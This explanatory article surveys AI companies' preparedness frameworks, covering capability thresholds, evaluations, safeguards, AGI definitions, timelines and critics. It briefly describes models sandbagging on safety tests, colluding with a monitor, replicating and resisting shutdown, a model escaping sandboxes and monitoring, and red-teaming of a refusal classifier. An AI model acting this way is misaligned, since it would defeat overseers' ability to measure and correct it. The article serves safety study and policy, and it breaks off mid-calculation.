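# How Frontier AI Developers Prepare for Systems That Match or Exceed Human Performance

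## What is a preparedness framework?

A preparedness framework is a published policy in which an AI company sets out in advance how it will respond if one of its models becomes able to help cause a catastrophe. It describes the abilities that would worry the company, the tests that should detect them, and the protections that must then be in place. These policies come from frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such a policy as of December 2025.

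Preparedness frameworks mostly address very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI handles lesser problems under other policies. Cohere's framework, by contrast, also covers discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

### From threat to decision

Most frameworks move from a threat model to a capability threshold, an evaluation, a safeguard and finally a decision. The example below follows one test result through these steps to show how they connect. The case and its numbers are invented, but the procedures come from real policies.

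Suppose a developer has nearly finished a new language model. Its biosecurity staff have already written a threat model, which describes who could cause what harm and by which steps. Their threat model concerns a person who has a biology degree but no weapons experience, and who wants to kill many people with a known pathogen. This person would have to settle on a plan, obtain materials, grow the pathogen, prepare it for use and release it. (OpenAI divides its biological tests into roughly the same five stages.) The staff conclude that most such attackers would get stuck in the laboratory, when an experiment fails and nobody is there to tell them why.

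The staff use the threat model to derive a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company must act. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework (2024) does this by finding the main paths by which a model could cause harm, then defining the threshold as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so. In the invented case, a model crosses the threshold if it can substantially help a person with basic training to make a known pathogen, compared with what that person could manage without it. Researchers call this difference uplift. A model that only recites a textbook provides almost none, because the attacker could have used the textbook instead. OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise as AI is added to ordinary software.

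Nobody can test that threshold directly without helping an amateur build a weapon, so the developer uses a dangerous-capability evaluation as a proxy. In each of its 200 questions, a laboratory procedure has gone wrong and the model must find the fault. Before running the evaluation, the staff decide that a score of 70 percent will count as a warning. (OpenAI calls this kind of pre-set score an "indicative threshold".) The model scores 78 percent, so the result counts as a warning.

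The testers got the score of 78 percent by using a variant of the model that does not refuse questions, giving it search and software tools, and letting it reason at length. The version meant for customers scores 9 percent because it refuses most of the questions, so its score shows almost nothing about its capability. Bringing out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and testers do it because a determined attacker would try the same things. OpenAI treats the result of even a careful attempt as a lower bound, since people keep finding better techniques after the test is over.

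A score of 78 percent still does not settle whether the model has crossed the threshold. Finding a fault on paper is easier than fixing it in the laboratory, and an amateur may be unable to act on a correct answer. The developer could commission a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model, but that would take months. Anthropic (2026) described a similar difficulty with real models. They passed most of the quick biological tests, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. Yet those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Anthropic put the safeguards in place as a precaution. The invented developer does the same and treats the threshold as crossed.

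This triggers the safeguards that the policy attaches to the threshold. The developer trains the model to refuse and adds a classifier, a second model that reads the conversation and blocks exchanges about weapons. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could remove the refusals and run the model without the classifier. The developer then hires specialists to test the safeguards by attacking them. Three of their 500 attempts get a useful answer, all using the same trick, which the engineers then block.

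Senior staff then decide separately whether to continue training, whether to let the company's own staff use the model, and whether to release it. In this example they allow all three, with extra logging of internal use. They could have gone ahead without the new safeguards if the score had been 55 percent, but the policy would have required them to hold the release if the specialists had kept breaking the classifier. Under the stricter scheme in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer that cannot stop users from getting this kind of help should not deploy the model at all, even inside the company. A developer that cannot protect the weights should avoid developing further models with such abilities until it can.

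In its December 2025 comparison of twelve policies, METR found that nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Companies also mostly judge their own compliance. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee provides oversight.

### What "matches or exceeds people" can mean

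Several of these companies say openly that they want to build AI that matches or exceeds human ability. What counts as reaching that goal depends on which people and which tasks the AI is compared with. OpenAI's 2018 charter used the labour market as its standard, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI has since made AGI less central to its public language, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), a report on the principles that its chief executive Sam Altman published in April 2026.

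Google DeepMind's researchers objected early to the economic yardstick. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", pointed out that some tasks people associate with intelligence have no clear price, and that legal or social reasons might keep a system from ever doing a job it is capable of. They proposed grading systems on both how well they perform and how wide a range of non-physical tasks they can handle. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, and the next level (first called "Virtuoso", later "Exceptional") means the 99th. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals at "Emerging", the lowest level of general AI.

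By their reading, OpenAI's definition roughly matches the 99th-percentile level, while many other definitions fit the 50th. So two people can use the same word for systems with very different capabilities.

The choice of comparison group matters as much as the percentile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind proposal, would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, across ten faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. On specialised work, beating the median of that group is probably easier than beating the median of people skilled at the task. But the later proposal is stricter about breadth, because it treats falling below the median on even one faculty as a significant weakness.

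Anthropic mostly avoids the term AGI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI". His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks at a time, and whose owner could run millions of copies. This goes well beyond matching people and is close to superintelligence, the usual term for AI that far exceeds the most capable people across most cognitive tasks. The highest level on Google DeepMind's scale is also close to superintelligence. Fortune (2024) summarised that level as performing a wide range of tasks better than all humans, including some that no human can do.

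The differences between definitions of AGI matter more because AI abilities rise unevenly, so a system can meet one definition well before another. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, expects big gaps between the dates when different definitions are met. She notes that serious people already claim AGI has arrived, while others think it is a decade or more away.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures how unevenly a model performs across tasks relative to humans. It subtracts the human average from the model's score on each task and divides by the human standard deviation, so that results on different tasks can be compared. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a competition mathematics test and 1.02 below it on a test of visual puzzles. Its successor,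 Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations respectively. Two benchmarks are limited evidence, and the paper presents them only to illustrate the method.

A model can be dangerous without being general. The invented model with its 78 percent might be hopeless at visual puzzles, but that would not reduce the concern about pathogens. In 2023, Morris and Sohl-Dickstein's group warned of a similar risk, that a system might acquire strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning. A system can also surpass humans at a task without being dangerous. When Anthropic announced its first policy, it gave a program that only plays chess as an example of a system with no meaningful catastrophic risk, although chess programs have beaten every human for years. The frameworks therefore set thresholds for particular abilities, most often help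 with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Of these, AI research is the most closely linked to AGI, because a system that can do it could help build more capable successors.

### Ability, inclination and setting

The gap between 78 percent and 9 percent in the invented case is the difference between capability and propensity. A capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to elicit it, while a propensity is what a system "will tend to do", as Burnell and colleagues put it. Capability thresholds concern the former, which makes sense for threats where a person sets out to do harm, because that person supplies the intention. The model's tendency to refuse is then only a safeguard, and people are good at getting around it.

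That kind of harm is misuse. Harm can also come from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic separated the two from the start, while the first Google DeepMind framework described its risks in terms of people misusing models and left misaligned AI to future versions. Misalignment may involve no attacker, so the risk depends partly on whether the model *would* do the harmful thing.

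OpenAI lists several kinds of argument that a developer might make about a possibly misaligned model. The developer might argue that the model cannot carry out the harm on its own, which is a claim about capability. It might argue that the model reliably follows human values or instructions, which is a claim about propensity and much harder to establish by testing. Or it might leave both questions open and argue that monitoring and restricted permissions would stop the model in time. Tests also do not fully separate capability from propensity, because a model inclined to underperform on safety tests (researchers call this sandbagging) would score too low on capability.

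A model's risks also depend on where it is deployed. External deployment means release to customers or the public. Internal deployment means use by the developer's own staff and systems, often well before any release. Internal deployment largely avoids the risk of misuse by outsiders, but a misaligned model could do a lot of damage there because it may have access to the company's code and computers. OpenAI's rules for cyber capabilities reflect this difference. At the lower of two thresholds, they require safeguards against misuse before external deployment and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment.

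### Where the idea came from

The idea behind these frameworks came from METR, which in 2023 was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a California nonprofit. In its post of 26 September 2023, METR argued that conditional promises could appeal both to people who wanted AI development halted and to people who thought it too early to worry, since a developer would stop only if tests found danger. It offered such policies as a first step and expected voluntary commitments to fall short without regulation. Anthropic published the first such policy that same month and credited ARC Evals with the idea. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, explained the policy's "if-then" structure to governments that November: if a system shows certain dangerous capabilities, then Anthropic will neither deploy it nor train more powerful models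 until certain safeguards are in place. OpenAI (2025) dates the first version of its Preparedness Framework to December 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies.

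## Why do developers say they must prepare for AI that matches or exceeds people?

Frontier developers make one argument for preparing early and another for building the technology at all. A person can accept either argument without the other, though people often conflate them. Someone who wants AI development stopped, for example, might still want companies to prepare in case it continues.

Google DeepMind has published a detailed case for preparing. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how the company hopes to avoid "severe harm", meaning incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity. Their reasoning comes down to this:

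1. AI that matches or exceeds very able people could plausibly arrive within a few years.
2. It could enable harms so large that nobody can afford to wait for the first one and learn from it.
3. Progress may speed up, which would leave little time to build safeguards once the danger is obvious.
4. Capabilities grow smoothly enough, relative to the resources that go into them, for tests to give some warning.
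5. So developers should test for dangerous capabilities and build safeguards before they have firm evidence of needing them.

For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend that a company release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it, because premature rules can do more harm than good. Their example is airline deregulation, which brought economic gains without making flying less safe. Severe harms are the exception, and have to be addressed before they happen. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule that out on paper before testing one.

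Early safeguards are based on little evidence, and some will turn out to be useless or excessive. As a compromise, Google DeepMind prepares for capabilities it can foresee from current methods and leaves the rest for later, including most of the problems specific to superintelligence.

### What the argument assumes

Shah and colleagues expect developers to keep improving AI as they do now until at least about 2030, by training systems on more computation and data and finding better algorithms to use both. The computation in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, while the amount needed to reach a given level of language performance halved roughly every eight months. Together, those rates amount to an elevenfold gain each year. A 2024 analysis they cite looked for technical obstacles in electricity, chips, data and hardware speed, and found none that should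 prevent a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, if somebody is willing to pay hundreds of billions of dollars.

A stall in AI progress would do little harm to the plan, because it would also reduce the dangers. A switch to a very different method of developing AI would be worse, since many of the planned safeguards would no longer apply.

Developers also see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. By 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins more accurately than any scientist. These tasks have clear right answers, so they are weaker evidence about work such as running a company. Google DeepMind admits that the last step of this argument is "somewhat anecdotal", because it rests on having looked for a principled reason why AI would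 stop at human parity and not found one. If AI does keep improving past that level, human supervisors will eventually face work they cannot judge. Google DeepMind therefore wants AI systems to help with the supervision, for instance by having two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers.

The assumption about acceleration has some mathematics behind it. Suppose that AI systems do all the research needed to improve AI software, on a fixed stock of chips. Let *A* be the efficiency of the software. In a standard economic model of how research produces ideas,

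*dA/dt = k · A^(1 + λ − β)*

where *k* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra research effort speeds things up, and *β* measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If *λ/β* is greater than 1, doubling the research effort eventually more than doubles efficiency. Better software then amounts to more research effort, and growth runs away.

Some estimates of this ratio are below 1 and others are above it. Computer chess has the best data, and the estimate there is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be 1. In several fields with poorer data, the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model ignores the chips that experiments use up, which makes its results too optimistic, but it also leaves out growth in the supply of chips, which makes them too cautious.

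Newer evidence makes some acceleration look more likely than it did in April 2025. According to Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, METR staff spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic. They found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80 percent of the speed-up. However, most of that contribution came from AI assisting researchers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. OpenAI said in September that "fully autonomous" self-improvement "is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

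Early preparation would be hard if dangerous abilities appeared suddenly, so the plan also relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities don't jump when computation, data and research effort rise gradually. Scores on broad benchmarks mostly support this. Scores on single tasks rise less smoothly, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where scores went from chance level to over 90 percent in one step, and the two they describe each involved about ten times more training computation.

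Preparedness frameworks probably depend on this assumption more than on any other, because a capability threshold is useful only if tests catch a model before it is far past the threshold. The assumption is about progress relative to inputs, not over time. If AI takes over the research, the inputs could surge, and a company that tests every few months might see what looks like a jump. Outsiders could also find a better way to prompt a model already on sale, which would give its users abilities that nobody had tested.

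### How early the work has to start

How much warning a developer needs depends on how long the safeguard takes. Suppose it takes *T* months to build, and the length of task that AI can do (measured by how long a skilled person would need) doubles every *D* months. If models become dangerous at task length *H*, the developer must start when they reach

*H × 2^(−T/D)*.

If a safeguard takes 12 months and the doubling time is 4 months, that is 2^(−3), or one eighth of the dangerous length. With a 7-month doubling time, it is 2^(−12/7), or about 30 percent. Both doubling times are close to published estimates. METR's long-run average for 2019 to 2025 is about 7 months, and in April 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

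If the dangerous task takes a person 160 hours, about a month of work, the developer has to begin work on the safeguard when models can do 20-hour tasks under the faster trend, or 49-hour tasks under the slower one. If it plans for the slower trend but progress follows the faster one, it starts at 49 hours, models reach 160 hours less than seven months later, and the safeguard is five months late.

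Laws take longer to put in place than safeguards. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every 4 months, it grows 64-fold in two years. Work on a law that takes two years would therefore have to start when models can do tasks one sixty-fourth of the dangerous length, or two and a half hours in this example. Most legislators would see the danger as remote at that point.

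The formula depends on *H*, which nobody knows for a given threat, and task length may be a poor guide to danger. If models become dangerous at half the length the developer assumed, it has one doubling time less warning than it expected. A longer doubling time gives developers more warning, which is part of the appeal of Amodei's calls to slow down. He thinks even "an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

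### How near is human-level AI?

The case for preparing requires only that human-level AI might be near. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible by 2030, using the 99th-percentile level on Google DeepMind's scale as their standard. Amodei was bolder, arguing in January 2026 that powerful AI could be two years away, as Semafor reported. According to Das (2025), in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, OpenAI predicted in late 2025 that AI might make small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, though this forecast was about science, not when AGI would arrive.

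People outside the companies have tended to expect a longer wait. Three surveys asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave even odds of this happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. But the institute said in another 2026 report that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

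Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a standard that covers every occupation isn't met until AI can do the one it is worst at. Medians also don't show the chance of early arrival, which matters most for preparation. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast of AI as consequential as the industrial revolution had a median of 2040, but it gave a 15 percent chance of arrival by 2030. AI forecasts have a poor track record as well. An analysis of 95 predictions made before 2015 could not distinguish the experts' from the amateurs'.

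AI could cause severe harm before it reaches AGI. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, The Indian Express reported. Damage on that scale would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, whether or not the agents counted as AGI.

### Why build it at all?

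In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two of his co-founders gave two reasons for building superintelligence despite the risks. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought trying to stop it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult".

Some developers have personal reasons to want AI's benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that each dollar spent on innovation returns at least $4 to society, so cheaper research should benefit society widely. They also note that, even before the pandemic, an estimated 57 percent of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not read a simple text, and hope that AI tutors could help. But most of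 their evidence comes from systems well short of AGI, such as a trial in which practising with GPT-4 improved people's results on school mathematics problems. This evidence supports building useful AI more strongly than it supports building AI that far exceeds people.

The other reason developers give is that someone else will build it. OpenAI argued in 2023 that costs fall every year, the number of developers keeps rising, and a ban would require something like global surveillance, which might still fail. This argument supports a careful company joining in only if the others would go nearly as fast without it and its presence does more to make them safer than to speed them up.

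In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends that last step with what he calls the "Race to the Top". A company at the frontier is supposed to show that a responsible practice is possible, then let the market spread it. He says the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. As an example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies soon take an interest in the practice.

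Some evidence fits this account. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks after Anthropic did, though METR and governments were also pressing for them. A clearer case came in September 2026, when Amodei announced Anthropic's new commitment to embedded evaluators and Altman soon promised to match it.

Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Critics think this undermines the argument. In his newsletter post *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei rules out doing very much because others will go ahead regardless. In December 2026, he argued that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that the practices are still "woefully inadequate". Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals or how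 much safer it has made them, so this part of the argument rests on judgement.

If other companies will build equally capable models, one company's safeguards give the public only limited protection. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who runs into one developer's protections can switch to a less secure model.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman defend commercial competition as a source of progress and a check on concentrated power, and add that countries need capable AI for their security. They no longer say that superintelligence is nearly impossible to stop. They write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control of the future, and ask every frontier lab to commit to the same. If every lab sincerely did so, the argument that others will build it anyway would be much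 weaker.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the situation is so exceptional. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay between AI becoming capable and the economy changing, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want proof, so they think society will have time to adapt. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model, in places such as email filters and software security. They also worry that policies designed around superintelligence would concentrate power in a few companies. Some economists also expect modest effects, including Daron Acemoglu, who predicted in 2024 that AI would add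 no more than 0.9 percent to US output over ten years.

Developers can accept much of this. Google DeepMind's plan also includes hardening society's defences, for example by using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly. But slow adoption is less reassuring when the harm doesn't depend on widespread adoption. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, without redesigning a factory or persuading a regulator. AI companies also adopt their own models quickly. By Anthropic's own index, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February 2026.

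The objection weakens forecasts that predict economic upheaval from test scores more. The developer behind Tech Trenches used Claude's coding tools every day during the period in which METR measured faster progress, but says he avoided the newest model for most of that year. He accepts METR's measurement and thinks it is consistent with his experience, because the tests are well specified, unlike his codebase.

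### Is building it the real danger?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object that companies develop AI systems through training and cannot choose the goals those systems end up with. They say a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reasons to take the resources people need and would be able to do so, and that humanity would not get a second attempt. If they are right, better preparation is no substitute for an international halt.

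The more limited Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. People can sign it without thinking that extinction is likely. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Amodei argues that a pause in AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed it could be built safely.

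The point about authoritarian states is an argument against one country or company stopping alone. It is a much weaker argument against a halt that binds everyone, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want. Zvi has asked Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined. It is fair to ask whether anyone could enforce such a halt. OpenAI partly answered this in its 2023 post, where it proposed an international inspectorate for superintelligence and suggested that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way".

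The remaining belief is that developers can build such AI safely, and critics have argued this point better so far. As Zvi points out, Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it. Shah and colleagues make a more modest claim in Google DeepMind's plan. They think people can supervise systems moderately more capable than themselves, even if the same methods would not work on superintelligence. For more capable systems, they hope each generation of aligned AI will help align the next, and they call their plan a research agenda with many open problems.

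### Do the warnings serve the companies?

A more cynical explanation is that developers talk about danger to advertise a powerful product and encourage rules that rivals cannot afford. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei asked the industry to slow down on 12 September 2026, ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company's shares began trading on 19 November, and his second essay followed on 30 November. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes a similar tension at xAI, whose head, Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's warning after the company had raised $20 billion to expand.

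The blogger admits that he cannot prove anyone timed the warnings to coincide with model launches. The dates are weak evidence because Anthropic releases models so often that almost anything it publishes will appear near a launch. A commercial motive also would not make the warnings false. Yudkowsky and Soares, who have no model to sell, give more alarming warnings than any company does.

Some of the caution seems to have cost money. Amodei says Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026. In its filing before the share sale, the company also told investors that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. Tech Trenches thinks something really was delayed, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. But it notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone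 decides when the safety work is finished.

The worry about rivals is harder to dismiss. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". The companies can answer that they want to spare small developers. OpenAI argued in 2023 against licences or audits for models below a high capability threshold, and the law Amodei proposes would apply only at or near the frontier. But a challenger would then face the full cost of testing and waiting just as it became a serious competitor, and it would have far less money than a company that has just sold shares in an $81 billion offering.

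## How does OpenAI's Preparedness Framework work?

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. In May 2026 it issued a separate document on its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but by early December it did not appear to have published a replacement. Version 2 is therefore probably still in force, alongside newer practices for training and internal use.

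### Which dangers OpenAI tracks

OpenAI deliberately set a high bar for "severe harm" (thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars), so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. A capability that could lead to such harm becomes a Tracked Category if the risk meets five criteria that OpenAI adapted partly from Meta's framework:

1. Plausible: there is a believable chain of causes leading from the AI's abilities to the harm.
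2. Measurable: tests can track how close models are to enabling it.
3. Severe: the harm would reach the bar above.
4. Net new: people could not cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it after it starts.

OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Self-improvement doesn't directly hurt anyone, but OpenAI includes it because a rapid acceleration in AI research might be hard to track and impossible to undo.

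Nuclear weapons are not on the list, even though they could cause severe harm. Much of the knowledge needed to build one is classified and the materials are hard to get, so OpenAI says it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It instead made nuclear and radiological capabilities a Research Category, which means it studies them but has not yet set thresholds.

The other four Research Categories concern what a model might do on its own. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation means surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources. The remaining two are sandbagging and undermining safeguards, for instance by colluding with a model that is supposed to be monitoring it. (Persuasion, which the first version covered, is now handled under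 other policies.)

OpenAI lists only "potential" responses for these categories. If a model sandbags, testers should find a way around it or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. If a model has dangerous capabilities in a tracked category and can also undermine safeguards, OpenAI has to account for that ability when it argues that the safeguards work.

### The High and Critical thresholds

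Each tracked category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it creates a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with 2021 tools | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human help when connected to equipment |
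| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

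A High rating in any category requires tighter security. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. Cybersecurity is the only category where a High rating clearly requires safeguards against misalignment as well, before large-scale internal use. OpenAI explains that a model able to hack and act alone might get past the company's sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) and monitoring, which OpenAI needs to track every other risk.

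OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it develops a model at the Critical level, even if it never plans to release the model. For all three categories, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 has no such standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity and set out the required safeguards.

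The self-improvement thresholds are unusual because they measure AI against OpenAI's own staff and pace of work. Fixing the comparison at 2024 keeps the standard constant as researchers get used to better tools. But applying it requires estimating how much the same researchers would get done with 2024 tools.

OpenAI treats a superhuman research scientist as a leading indicator of Critical self-improvement and faster model generations as a lagging one. Its example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at a fifth of the time. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have advanced about three generations before the lagging indicator confirmed that it had crossed the threshold. An early warning therefore depends on recognising a "superhuman research-scientist agent", a term version 2 does not define further.

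OpenAI rates each category separately, so Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity does not establish whether Astra or any other OpenAI model has reached High in self-improvement. A High rating in self-improvement would require only the tighter security. OpenAI treats that rating mainly as a deadline by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical.

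Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, accepts that models rated below High in self-improvement aren't frightening in that respect. But in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) tentatively wanted a High rating to trigger safeguards against misalignment inside the company. This seems right, since a misaligned model that does the work of a research engineer would have many chances to interfere with the next model.

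He also found the other thresholds vague. The biological one could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices to make a weapon, or all of them. The High cyber threshold depends on automation, yet a model might make human hackers far more dangerous well before it can replace them.

### From a test result to a decision

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents for internal use only that are much more capable than earlier ones. An existing model must go through the process again if OpenAI significantly changes how it can be used, for instance by letting customers train it further or by publishing its weights.

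OpenAI staff first run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The invented model's score of 78 percent on laboratory problems would go into this report, along with anything that might make the score misleading. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal group of safety leaders, which weighs all the evidence, not only the scores. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.

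If a model has crossed a threshold, or looks likely to, staff work on safeguards and describe them in a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each one to safeguards, and choose how to measure each safeguard and how well it has to perform. They also estimate the risk that remains. For misuse, OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument:

- Users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, because it refuses and resists attempts to trick it.
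- Monitoring would catch them before they did too much harm.
- Only people who can be trusted have access.

One of these safeguards can be enough for a given route to harm. For example, OpenAI could in principle justify releasing a model that helps with hacking and rarely refuses, as long as only vetted security teams can use it.

Version 2 also dropped a poor method of checking safeguards, in which OpenAI reran its capability tests on the protected model and looked for a lower score. The public version of the invented model, which scored 9 percent, would have done well on that check even if its refusals were fragile. Stein-Perlman called the old method "deeply confused" and credited OpenAI for replacing it with tests of the safeguards themselves.

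The Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or says the safeguards are inadequate and suggests changes. Its chair makes any decision required of the group. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, and can accept the remaining risk and also decide without the group. Company leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and members serve one-year terms. A board committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

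On paper, only the board can overrule the chief executive. But Stein-Perlman expects OpenAI to do "whatever leadership wants", and doubts that the advisory group, the committee or the board would succeed if they objected. Version 2 does let employees ask for summaries of the test results and raise concerns about violations, which makes it harder for leadership to ignore a warning quietly.

### How much assurance is enough?

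OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, promised stronger requirements for what this means in practice. Stein-Perlman objected that the text names kinds of safeguard without saying how sure OpenAI must be that they work. In his view, this leaves so much room for judgement that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

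A simple calculation shows why the missing number matters. Suppose the specialists from the invented example attack the repaired classifier 500 more times and never succeed. If the true success rate were 0.6 percent, they would still have about a 5 percent chance of seeing no successes:

*(1 − 0.006)^500 ≈ 0.05*

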